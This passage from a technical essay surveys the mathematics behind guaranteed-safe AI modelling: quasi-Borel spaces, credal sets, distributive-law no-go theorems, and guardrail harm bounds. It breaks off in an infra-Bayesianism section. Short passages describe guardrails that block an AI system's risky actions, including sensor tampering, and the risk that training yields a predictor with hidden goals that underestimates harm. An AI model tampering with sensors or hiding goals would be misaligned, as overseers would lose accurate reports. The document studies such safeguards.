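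Aumann's theorem remains true, but it assumes that every measurable set of pairs can be built from rectangles. This can fail in a quasi-Borel space of pairs, where the set of pairs (f, x) with f(x) = 1 is measurable but cannot be built that way. The definition also limits how much a random function can vary. *Dilations and information flow axioms in categorical probability* (2022) describes the random elements when all values are 0 or 1. Each comes from one Borel set in the plane, and r selects a slice of it. No slice has a higher rank than the whole set, so the functions that a single random function can produce have bounded rank, even though the space contains functions of every rank.

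Heunen and colleagues illustrate the theory with a Bayesian regression in Anglican. In simplified notation, with x as the dose and f(x) as the response, the program is:

```
s ~ normal(0, 3)
b ~ normal(0, 3)
f = the function x ↦ s·x + b
observe 2.5 from normal(f(1), 0.5)
observe 3.8 from normal(f(2), 0.5)
observe 4.5 from normal(f(3), 0.5)
observe 6.2 from normal(f(4), 0.5)
observe 8.0 from normal(f(5), 0.5)
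return f
```

The first three lines of code define a distribution over straight lines with random slope and intercept. Each "observe" statement multiplies the weight of a straight line f by the probability density of the measured response, assuming that f is the true curve and the measurement error is about 0.5. Dividing by the total weight gives the new distribution over functions that the program returns.

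Before the measurements, the predicted response to a dose of 6 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 18. Afterwards, it has a mean of 9.0 and a standard deviation of 0.52. If the dose is also uncertain, with a normal distribution around 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the response rises to 0.85. This prediction applies a random function to a random number, which is the operation in Aumann's theorem.

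The calculation did not need quasi-Borel spaces, however, because s and b determine a straight line, and one can work with those two numbers instead. Heunen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that rewriting the program in terms of s and b affects all of it. In their version, the "observe" lines do not use s or b, so to fit a polynomial instead of a straight line, one changes only the definition of f.

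### Recursion, and what the approach gives up

A dosing program might contain a loop that draws doses at random until one falls in the permitted range. In principle the loop could run forever. The standard way to give it a meaning is to take the limit of versions that stop after one round, two rounds, and so on. This requires an order on results, from less defined to more defined, in which increasing sequences have limits. Vákár and colleagues added such an order to quasi-Borel spaces in 2019, and the combined theory still has function spaces. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs via a Dependent Refinement Type System* (2024) uses this theory as the foundation for automatic checks on programs.

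*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) explains that quasi-Borel spaces give the same probability theory as the standard approach for standard Borel spaces, which include the real line, finite lists of real numbers and countable sets. The two approaches differ only for spaces that are not standard Borel.

Standard probability theory can describe noise as a curve whose value at every dose is an independent coin flip, as long as one asks about only countably many fixed doses. Quasi-Borel spaces have no such random function, because values that are independent at every real number are too irregular to be a measurable function of r and x together. Modellers will rarely need one, since they usually describe continuous noise by its accumulated effect, which is a continuous path.

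Familiar theorems also need new proofs, and some of the new versions are weaker. For example, de Finetti's theorem lets a statistician treat a sequence of observations whose order carries no information as independent draws from one unknown distribution. The theorem fails for some measurable spaces. Heunen and colleagues proved a version for all quasi-Borel spaces, but only for finite stretches of the sequence.

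Independence is also awkward to state. *Formal verification of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) developed logics for proving properties of programs on top of quasi-Borel spaces. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (Ho, Wu and Raad, 2026) reports that one of these logics can express the independence of two outputs only by giving their full joint distribution. Its alternative treats a program as a random variable and adds a new, independent dimension to the space of outcomes each time the program draws a random number. Independence is then a basic statement of the logic. For example, a well-known algorithm turns two independent uniform random numbers into two independent normal ones. The new logic can state that the outputs are independent, and that they no longer are if the same number is used for both inputs.

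This alternative also has drawbacks. It allows functions from reals to reals that are not measurable in the ordinary sense, and it does not yet handle unbounded recursion. Someone who wants recursion, only ordinary measurable functions, and direct statements about independence cannot yet have all three.

### Do safety models need the general result?

Probabilists worked with random functions long before 2017, by restricting which functions they allowed. For continuous curves, one can define a distance under which the curves form a standard Borel space. Small changes in the curve and the dose then cause small changes in the response, so application is continuous and therefore measurable. Gaussian processes, a popular way to put probabilities on smooth curves, fit into this space. The same strategy covers most of the random functions that a safety model is likely to contain:

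| Uncertain object | How standard theory represents it |
|---|---|
| Straight-line dose curve | Two numbers |
| Neural network controller | Its list of weights |
| Gaussian process, or motion with continuous noise | A space of continuous functions |
| Path of a hybrid system whose variables sometimes jump | A space of functions with well-behaved jumps |
| Any measurable function that one module may pass to another | No measurable space covers them all |

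The proof of Aumann's theorem also suggests that the failure is unlikely to matter in practice, because the proof needs functions of unlimited rank. If the rank is bounded in advance, a suitable choice of measurable sets exists, and nobody writes a dosing program whose curves exceed every countable bound on rank.

A 2024 call for proposals from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists what a modelling language for safety should be able to represent, including differential equations with and without noise, Markov decision processes, hybrid systems, neural controllers and programs in a functional probabilistic language. The call mentions large language models as a special case of the last item. Standard theory can describe nearly all of these one at a time. A language model's output, for example, causes no difficulty because it is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Aumann's theorem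 is an obstacle only for the general programming language, in which any function can be an input or output.

Even for programs, one can often avoid function spaces. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) works with traces, which record what happens in a run and form a standard Borel space. It derives a form of Bayes' rule that inference algorithms can use directly.

The better argument for quasi-Borel spaces is that they make it easier to reason about programs composed from separate modules. Suppose a pharmacologist writes a module that returns an uncertain dose curve, and a hospital writes another that accepts any curve and plans a treatment. With function spaces, a single proof about the planning module can cover every curve it might receive. Without them, the proof has to refer to the parameters of a particular family of curves, such as slopes or weights, and somebody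 must revise it when the pharmacologist changes the family. ARIA says in the call for proposals that it cares more about the length of a description than about how hard it is to compute with, and by that standard it is an advantage to need only one proof for all families of curves.

Researchers on probabilistic programming have largely accepted this argument. *NeSyCat* (2026) calls quasi-Borel spaces the preferred foundation for languages of this kind. *GradInf* (2026) uses them to define a language for estimating gradients, and *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) uses them for a language in which programmers customise how probabilities are computed. *Quasi-Borel Spaces in Rocq* encodes the spaces and their theory of integration in an existing proof assistant.

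### Kammar's project

ARIA funded an attempt to use quasi-Borel spaces as a common foundation for safety models. Ohad Kammar, one of the inventors of these spaces, led the project at the University of Edinburgh. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) quotes ARIA's description of the plan, in which Kammar's team would design a formal language based on quasi-Borel spaces, in a form that computers could type-check and keep under version control. Other teams would then embed their own formalisms in this language, or embed it in theirs.

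One published paper that credits the grant is Ahman, Kammar and Møgelberg's *A Convenient Fibration for Dependently-Typed Probability Theory*, from the 2026 LICS conference on logic in computer science. It extends quasi-Borel spaces to dependent types, which are types that vary with a value. For example, a dose curve might be defined only up to the patient's maximum safe dose, which is itself uncertain.

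The main theorem in the paper concerns conditional expectation, such as a patient's expected response given the result of a blood test. In classical theory, the test is fixed and the expectation is a function of its result. Ahman and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity assumptions, the expectation can also depend measurably on the choice of test. A model could therefore include a program that chooses a test at random or based on earlier data. This goes beyond classical measure theory because the test, which is itself a function, is a variable in the theorem.

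The paper describes spaces in which one could interpret a modelling language, but it does not define the language or embed the other teams' formalisms in it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the project as closed, which may mean only that the grant has ended. The project's original description gave imprecise probability as an example of a formalism that might have to contain quasi-Borel spaces rather than fit inside them. A distribution on a quasi-Borel space gives every measurable event a single probability, so it cannot represent a choice whose probabilities are unknown. Researchers usually represent such choices with sets of distributions, such as credal sets.

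## Chance combined with ignorance

A chemical plant has two layers of protection against overpressure, a shut-off valve and a relief vent. Suppose tests show that each layer fails at most 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in at most one emergency in 10,000. But if a single fault can disable both, they may fail together in as many as one emergency in 100. Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish these cases, yet a world model with a single probability distribution must specify a particular degree of dependence.

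In its 2024 call for proposals, ARIA argued that probability alone does not allow for enough ignorance. Following a suggestion by Jeannette Wing, it asked for system descriptions that define a class of probabilistic models. A system would count as correct only if, in every model in the class, the probability of harm stayed below a limit set by society.

Jobst Heitzig's reply to Omohundro went further, doubting that probabilistic models suit human behaviour or unique large-scale events such as existential risks. An engineer can test a valve thousands of times and count the failures, but there is no such record for an event that can happen only once. Heitzig thought it natural to judge a system by its worst case instead.

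### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think one distribution is enough. If you don't know whether the failures are dependent, you can give each possibility a probability and take the average. Suppose you think it equally likely that the layers fail independently and that they always fail together. The probability of a double failure is then about 0.5 per cent, and you can use this number to choose the action with the best expected result.

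In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that people who refuse to assign a single probability to an event have no acceptable way to make decisions. In his example, someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. In the first, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. The second has the payoffs reversed. Taking both earns you $5 whether or not it rains. But if your probability of rain covers a wide range, each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so you might refuse both and miss the certain $5.

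This objection is weaker for verification, because a verifier assesses a complete policy, and the policy "accept both bets" earns $5 in every model in the class.

The average can also hide what a regulator most wants to know. It implies about five double failures in 1,000 emergencies at plants with this design, but the expected number is either 0.1 or 10, depending on whether the layers fail together. A Bayesian can keep the two cases separate and require the design to be safe enough in both. That is sensible, but the resulting guarantee is about a class of models and does not use the 50 per cent probability.

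Dalrymple (davidad) gives a case in which he thinks a single probability distribution fails altogether. You can bet on heads, on tails, or on a 20-sided die that wins 45 per cent of the time. A predictor arranges for the coin to land heads exactly when you bet on tails, so you lose any bet on the coin and the die is your best option. But whatever single probability you assign to heads, either heads or tails gets at least 50 per cent and looks better than the die. Dalrymple calls this "demonic nondeterminism", meaning that an adversary makes the choice that is left open.

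This example probably does not show a need for sets of distributions. One can state how the coin responds to each bet, and the world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already take the system's action as an input. Sets are more useful when nobody knows how the world responds, as with the two protective layers.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that the modeller treats as possible. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. According to nLab's *imprecise probability*, Isaac Levi introduced credal sets in 1980 and Peter Walley developed them further in 1991. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the lower probability is the lowest. A guarantee can then be a limit on the upper probability of harm.

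*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses a well-known example, the Ellsberg urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probabilities of green and blue may each be anything from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on green or blue. No single distribution justifies preferring red to both other colours, because green and blue have a combined probability of 2/3 and can't both be below 1/3.

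The credal set for the urn is a line segment, with all 60 balls green at one end and all blue at the other. The highest probability of any event occurs at a corner of the set, so here we only need to check the two endpoints.

For the chemical plant, the upper probability depends on what we know about how the failures are related:

| What we know, besides the 1 per cent limit for each layer | Upper probability that both fail |
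|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 0.0001 |
| They are independent except for power cuts, which disable both layers with probability at most 0.001 | about 0.0011 |
| Nothing | 0.01 |

In the last row, the worst distribution is the one where the layers always fail together. The middle row shows that partial knowledge helps, since an engineer who can limit the frequency of power cuts and rule out other common causes improves the guarantee ninefold.

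ARIA calls credal sets an "elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism. They work well for a single model, but difficulties arise when one combines models that contain both.

### Guessing a coin before or after the toss

Suppose an adversary guesses the result of a fair coin toss, and we know nothing about how he chooses his guess. If he guesses before the toss, he is right with probability 1/2, whatever his method. If he guesses after seeing the coin, he can match it always, never, or some of the time, so the probability that he is right can be anything from 0 to 1.

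In a program, each version has one line for the coin and one for the guess, and the versions differ only in the order of these lines. Neither line refers to the other, so if both just drew ordinary random numbers, swapping them would not change the result. Here the guarantee depends on the order, but if one team models the coin and another models the adversary, they might not have decided which comes first.

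In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) want a language in which programmers can swap unrelated lines, delete a choice whose result they never use, and move a choice out of an if-then-else when both branches begin with it. These rules let people draw a model as a diagram of boxes and wires without specifying the order of the steps.

The rules seem harmless, but they are too strong for anonymous choices. Write "a or b" for an open choice and mix(a, b) for a fair coin toss between a and b:

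```
a or b
= mix(a or b, a or b)       a toss between identical things changes nothing
= mix(a or b, b or a)       it doesn't matter which option we list first
= mix(a, b) or mix(b, a)    we can swap the toss and the choice
= mix(a, b) or mix(a, b)    the coin is fair
= mix(a, b)                 a choice between identical things changes nothing
```

The first line represents complete ignorance, and the last represents a fair coin. Anyone who accepts all the steps has to treat every unknown choice as a 50–50 chance, which makes it pointless to distinguish ignorance from chance. Every way of combining the two must therefore drop or modify at least one step.

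### The missing distributive law

Computer scientists often combine two kinds of choice with a distributive law. In arithmetic, the distributive law a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c turns a product of sums into a sum of products. Combining chance with ignorance would require a rule that turns a coin toss between sets of options into a set of options, each of which is a coin toss.

The obvious rule pairs every option in the first set with every option in the second. Suppose both sides of the coin lead to the set {a, b}. The toss should then change nothing, so the result should be {a, b}. But the rule pairs a with b as well as pairing each with itself, which adds a new option, half a and half b.

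Gordon Plotkin proved that no rule can avoid this if it meets two requirements. The rule must give consistent results when we rename the options, and it must leave simple cases alone, so that a toss between two identical sets is just that set and a toss between two single options is just a coin toss. Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel published his argument in 2006, and Zwart and Marsden (2020) explain it step by step in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*.

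Apply the supposed rule to a fair toss between {a, b} and {c, d}, and call the resulting set of distributions S.

- Rename c to a, and d to b. Both sides of the coin now lead to {a, b}, so the result must be {a, b}, with no randomness left. Before the renaming, each distribution in S must therefore have involved only a and c, or only b and d.
- Start again and rename c to b, and d to a. Both sides lead to {a, b} again, so each distribution in S involves only b and c, or only a and d.
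- A distribution that meets both conditions involves only one letter. So no distribution in S contains any randomness.
- Start again and rename b to a, and d to c. The toss is now between a and c, so the result must be an even mixture of a and c. But renaming letters can't create randomness, which is a contradiction.

*Don't Try This at Home* (2018) also rules out the opposite law, which would turn a set of coin tosses into a random choice between sets. Zwart and Marsden note that several researchers have published distributive laws that later turned out incorrect.

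A particular model with both kinds of uncertainty can still be analysed. For example, the Markov decision process behind ACAS X included both open choices of advisory and random events, and a computer solved it. As with Aumann's theorem, the obstacle is for general-purpose languages, which need a single rule for combining any two models.

### What convex sets repair

Plotkin's argument uses ordinary sets of options. If we replace {a, b} with the line segment from a to b, the set already contains the even mixture of a and b. A toss between two copies of the segment then gives the same segment, and the immediate contradiction disappears. Weak distributive laws, which drop one of the four conditions on an ordinary distributive law, are one way to derive such repairs. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* (2025) contributes to the theory of these laws.

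Filling in the segment allows the adversary to choose at random. This does not affect upper probabilities, because the highest value is still at a corner, but it can affect other claims. Suppose that in some plants both layers work perfectly, and in others each fails 1 per cent of the time, independently. In an even mixture of the two kinds of plant, each layer fails 0.5 per cent of the time, but both fail together twice as often as independence would predict. So "the layers fail independently" can be true of every distribution in the original set and false of some in the convex set.

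A more serious drawback is that the order of choices still matters. The adversary who guesses before the toss still matches the coin half the time, and the one who guesses after it can still match with any probability from 0 to 1. With convex sets, the step in the derivation above that swaps the toss and the choice no longer holds.

Bounds can also become looser when we combine models. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two games you play, and a hidden switch affects both. If the switch is on, you win nothing in either game. If it is off, you win $10 in the first game and lose $10 in the second. Your expected winnings are zero either way. But if we bound each game separately, we get $0 to $10 for the first and −$10 to $0 for the second, and averaging these bounds gives −$5 to $5, because this method ignores that the same switch affects both games.

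Now suppose somebody models each game as a separate module. The expected winnings are between $0 and $10 in the first module and between –$10 and $0 in the second. Combining the two convex sets gives a range from –$5 to $5. Reaching –$5 would require the switch to be on in the first game and off in the second, which is impossible because there is only one switch. The calculation is a sound over-approximation, but it doesn't account for the modules sharing an unknown.

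### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving each unknown choice a name and treating it as a two-way switch. A model then specifies one ordinary probability distribution for each combination of switch settings, so k switches give 2^k distributions. The convex set can still be recovered at the end by taking all weighted averages of these distributions.

In the pair of games, both modules refer to the same switch. The combined model has two settings, each with expected winnings of zero, so the bound is exact. If the games had separate switches, the modeller would give them different names, and the range from –$5 to $5 would be correct.

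Named choices also remove the ambiguity in the guessing game. An adversary who can't see the coin has one switch for his guess, so he matches the coin with probability 1/2 whatever the order of the program's lines. An adversary who sees the coin has two switches, one for his guess after heads and one for after tails, so his probability of matching it can be as low as 0 or as high as 1. The modeller now has to specify what the adversary can see, which is a fact about the world, instead of letting the order of the lines determine it by accident.

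The construction is "graded", meaning that each model carries a label, here a list of its switches. Two independently written models can be joined only if their lists share no names, so if both use the name "a", someone must first rename one of the switches. The label also blocks the collapse of ignorance into a fair coin. The second step of that derivation replaced "a or b" with "b or a" on one side of the coin only. With a named switch, reversing the order of the options reverses the meaning of "on", so the two sides would no longer respond to the switch in the same way.

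Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this system's bounds are never wider than those from combining convex sets directly, and are sometimes narrower, as in the two games. They also prove that treating any more models as equal would mean losing either the connection to convex sets or the rules for combining models, so a better theory could not simply remove the names.

This work was funded by ARIA's programme and addresses a real complaint about expressiveness. But the 2024 language allows only finitely many outcomes, has no loops, and can't take functions as inputs or return them as outputs. Liell-Cock and Staton suggest that quasi-Borel spaces might help with functions. Loops are difficult because a program that makes an unlimited number of unknown choices can produce sets with infinitely many corners.

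Their 2026 paper implements the theory as a working programming language called IMP. In one example, a robot must make two successful moves to reach its goal, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP calculates all four combinations of the extreme values and finds that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. If a programmer reuses a name by mistake when joining two models, the program doesn't compile.

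Exact bounds are expensive, because the number of settings doubles with each new switch. Twenty switches require over a million calculations. The problem is #P-hard in general, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely. IMP offers two cheaper methods:

- Interval arithmetic carries a lowest and a highest value through a single calculation. The resulting bounds are sound, but the method forgets that two parts of a model share a switch. For a program equivalent to the two games, it gives a range from –5 to 5 instead of exactly 0.
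- Gradient descent starts in the middle and adjusts the switches step by step towards the worst case. It may stop before it gets there, and then the result is too optimistic. In a test on larger versions of the Ellsberg urn, it stayed accurate up to nine colours.

Only the exact method and interval arithmetic are suitable for a safety guarantee, because the other methods may miss the worst case.

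### Probabilistic dependency graphs

People also need a practical way to write down what they believe, especially when their sources disagree. In *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, Richardson and Halpern (2020) propose a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows carry statements about the probability of one variable given others. Older diagrams called Bayesian networks look similar, but each describes a single consistent distribution. The arrows in a probabilistic dependency graph may contradict each other, so a modeller can add new information without first revising the old.

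Suppose one engineer reports that the valve fails 1 per cent of the time and another reports 2 per cent. The graph can include both reports. A scoring function measures how badly each possible distribution conflicts with the graph, using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the reports have equal weight, the distribution with the least conflict has a failure rate of about 1.4 per cent. Some conflict remains, so the modeller can tell that the reports are inconsistent.

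A guarantee should not use this compromise, because the second engineer may be right. A credal set containing every failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent would give an upper probability of 2 per cent. One can also keep the whole scoring function instead of just its minimum. Dalrymple now represents beliefs this way, with a function that gives each distribution a degree of incompatibility. A credal set is the special case in which the incompatibility is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

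Dalrymple considers Richardson's graphs the best syntax yet published for beliefs, but he points out that they have finitely many nodes, whereas a temperature that varies randomly at every point in space and time would need infinitely many. He also thinks that no finite graph can express "whatever Bob said, he's probably wrong", because the distributions far from Bob's don't form a convex set.

More general scoring functions would cover both cases, but there are many more of them than there are distributions, and modellers have less guidance on which to choose. The graphs are already hard to compute with. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating a graph's inconsistency is #P-hard.

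### When the bounds are too wide to use

Suppose the chemical plant installs three more protective layers, each of which fails at most 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five layers fail together at most once in ten billion emergencies. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the upper probability that all five fail is still 1 per cent, and adding more such layers would not lower it, because one fault might disable them all.

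When a single failure can cause an accident, the upper bound on the probability of an accident rises with the number of components. Suppose a plant has 100 components, each of which fails with probability at most 1 per cent and can cause an accident on its own. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident is at most about 63 per cent. If their dependence is unknown, the upper bound is 100 per cent, because the failures might never overlap. That bound is correct but uninformative, and better mathematics can't narrow it without information about what the components have in common.

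New information can widen the bounds on a probability. Suppose a warning light shows the result of a fair coin toss, but nobody knows whether the light is wired backwards. Before you look, the probability of heads is 1/2. After the light shows heads, the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, because it depends entirely on the wiring. Philosophers call this dilation. A sensible policy can ignore the light, but a model that updates on every sensor reading will produce a worse bound than one that doesn't.

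Wide sets also make decisions difficult. One common rule permits any option unless another is better under every distribution in the set. A commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objects that if you use this rule to make do with much less knowledge, "basically everything becomes permissible". But if a verifier requires safety under every distribution and the set is wide enough, it rejects every policy, including doing nothing, because each one leads to disaster under some distribution.

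Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that evidence can fail to narrow a very wide set of starting probabilities. Suppose your probability that a valve design is sound could be anything between 0 and 1, and you then get evidence that is 100 times as likely if the design is sound. A starting probability of 10 per cent rises to about 92 per cent. But a starting probability of one in a million rises only to about one in 10,000, and the set also contains far lower starting probabilities. The range after the evidence is still everything between 0 and 1, and no finite amount of such evidence will narrow it.

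If the range had started at 10 to 90 per cent, the same evidence would have narrowed it to between 92 and 99.9 per cent. Any theory of learning based on sets of distributions, including infra-Bayesianism, therefore has to start with a set that excludes some possibilities, and the truth may be one of those excluded.

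## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

A learner starts with a class of hypotheses and uses data to choose among them. Many theorems about learning assume realizability, which means that the true world is one of the hypotheses. This is reasonable for a board game, whose rules can be listed, but much less so for an agent in the physical world, because the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to describe. An exact description would have to include every person, every other computer and the agent itself. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it, so a class that contained an exact description would be intractably large.

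To see how much depends on realizability, it helps to start with a guarantee that assumes it.

### A bound on harm from plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each of which gives probabilities for future observations and for harm from any proposed action. It assigns each theory a prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to update this to a posterior as data come in.

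Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that expert is outvoted. Following the most pessimistic expert is safe, but it lets a single unreasonable expert veto everything. As a compromise, they propose following the most pessimistic expert among those still plausible.

To find the plausible theories, rank them by posterior and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The harm bound is then:

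P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all actions and at all times. The observations may depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to become implausible. Suppose the harm is a machine jamming, and there are two theories, each with a prior of 1/2. The true theory gives a 50 per cent chance of a jam on each run, and the false one gives 75 per cent.

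- After a jam, the posterior of the true theory falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Its reciprocal (one divided by the posterior) rises from 2 to 2.5.
- After a run without a jam, the posterior rises to 67 per cent and the reciprocal falls to 1.5.
- These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected reciprocal is still 2.

In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never increases in expectation. Ville's inequality therefore gives it at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, ten times its starting value of 2. So with probability at least 90 per cent, the true theory's posterior stays above 5 per cent forever. If α is just below 5 per cent, the true theory then remains plausible, so the most pessimistic plausible theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

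A simpler bound holds when observations are independent and come from the same distribution. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The guardrail can then use the single theory for which posterior times probability of harm is highest. That theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's, because its posterior is no higher. However, the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

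### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options has a random list of ten features, coded as zeros and ones. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent seeks high rewards, but if the reward in any round exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes.

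| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict risk limits, many at a limit of 10 per cent per action |
| Averages over all theories | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 0 | Few explosions, but it blocks almost every action and earns little |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory, α near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, frequent explosions |

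If the limit is a 10 per cent risk of explosion per action, an episode with 25 actions at that limit would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. For intermediate values of α, the pessimistic guardrail did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

Each theory has a prior of only 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 90 per cent confidence requires α to be below 1/10,000. Theories with almost no support can then block an action. A larger α weakens the guarantee, which disappears once α reaches 1/1,024. In the experiment, the guardrail still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem required, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

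### Where realizability enters

In the experiment, the hidden list was always among the 1,024 theories. The theorem also requires the true theory to be among those considered, because α has to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. If the true theory is not among them, its prior is zero, so no α is small enough.

In an example adapted from Bengio and colleagues, the machine jams on half its runs, but the guardrail's only theories are that it jams on 40 per cent or on 60 per cent. Each run without a jam multiplies the odds in favour of the 40 per cent theory by 1.5, and each jam divides them by 1.5. Since jams are as likely as not, the odds keep rising and falling without ever settling. Sooner or later, runs without a jam will outnumber jams by 12. The 60 per cent theory then has a posterior below 1 per cent, and a guardrail with α at 1 per cent drops it. The guardrail now reports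 a risk of at most 40 per cent, although the true risk is 50 per cent. At some later point, the posterior will favour the 60 per cent theory just as strongly.

When the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. But a theory can be close to the truth by this measure and badly wrong about harm. Suppose harm occurs once in 1,000 runs, and some harmless event occurs in 60 per cent of them. A theory that is right about the harmless event but gives harm a probability of one in 10,000 has a relative entropy of about 0.0014. A theory that is right about harm but gives the harmless event a probability of 50 per cent has a relative entropy of about 0.020. If these are the only theories, the guardrail's posterior eventually puts nearly all its weight on the one that underestimates harm by a factor of ten.

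Learning about harm from a sensor's records raises a separate difficulty. A theory about actual jams and a theory about what the jam sensor records make the same predictions while the sensor works, so no amount of data from that time can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided the theory about actual jams counts tampering as harm.

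### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes giving this system no goals and few means of acting, so that it can be intelligent without being a dangerous agent. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. People could use it for research or as a guardrail for other AI systems.

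The formal safety argument came a year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a website says that a drug is safe, the data record only that the website said so, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

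The 2024 theorem limits the risk of an action, whereas the 2026 theorem limits the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when Predictors are drawn at random, as at the start of training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

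Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate risk on many queries in a coordinated way. If harm required 30 underestimates, each with an independent probability of one half, R would be about one in a billion. But a single misconception could produce all 30 at once, just as a single fault can disable several protective layers in a chemical plant. They also argue that C should be small because training never rewards harmful effects. Both are plausibility arguments and do not rest on measurements of a trained system.

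The 2026 theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by the truth, so it does not require the true world to be among the hypotheses. If the posterior gives a 40 per cent chance of jamming for the machine that jams half the time, a Predictor that reports 40 per cent counts as accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior gives the relevant hazards realistic probabilities. The theorem therefore addresses the worry that the Predictor might acquire hidden goals, but a guarantee about the world still needs an assumption that connects the posterior to the truth.

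### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The 2024 paper lists partial theories among its open problems. If a theory could describe only part of the world, the guardrail might not need a single theory that is right about everything. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked on such theories since 2020, under the name infra-Bayesianism. In their approach, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, like the credal sets for the chemical plant. The agent values a plan by its worst expected reward over the set Ψ:

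E_Ψ[reward] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[reward]

Suppose an agent sees one bit per round. Each even-numbered bit follows a simple rule, such as repeating the previous bit. The odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. In even rounds, the agent can bet $1 on either value at even odds. In odd rounds, it can accept or decline a bet that pays $1.20 if the bit is 1 and loses $1 if the bit is 0.

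A Bayesian hypothesis also has to give probabilities for the odd bits, and the obvious choice is to treat them as fair coin tosses. A hypothesis with the right rule for the even bits still predicts those bits perfectly. But every odd bet then has an expected value of 10 cents, so the agent always accepts. If an opponent controls the odd bits and always chooses 0, the agent loses $1 in every odd round, and it never learns to stop if all its hypotheses treat these bits as coin tosses. More hypotheses about the odd bits would help against this opponent, but an opponent who can predict the agent could choose 0 whenever the agent accepts and 1 whenever it declines.

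An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify only the rule for the even bits. It is then the set of all distributions in which the even bits follow that rule, including those in which the odd bits depend on the agent's behaviour. The agent judges each bet by its worst expected value over this set, so it declines bets on odd bits, which are worth −$1, and accepts bets on even bits, which are worth $1. The true world belongs to the set, even though the agent could never describe it fully.

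The agent may have to learn which rule is right. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates, one of which is correct, and always bets with the majority of those that have made no mistakes so far. Each lost bet on an even bit eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the agent loses at most nine of these bets. Each loss leaves it $2 worse off than a win would, so over any number of rounds it ends up at most $18 behind an agent that knew the rule from the start, whatever the odd bits are.

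### Keeping plans consistent after an observation

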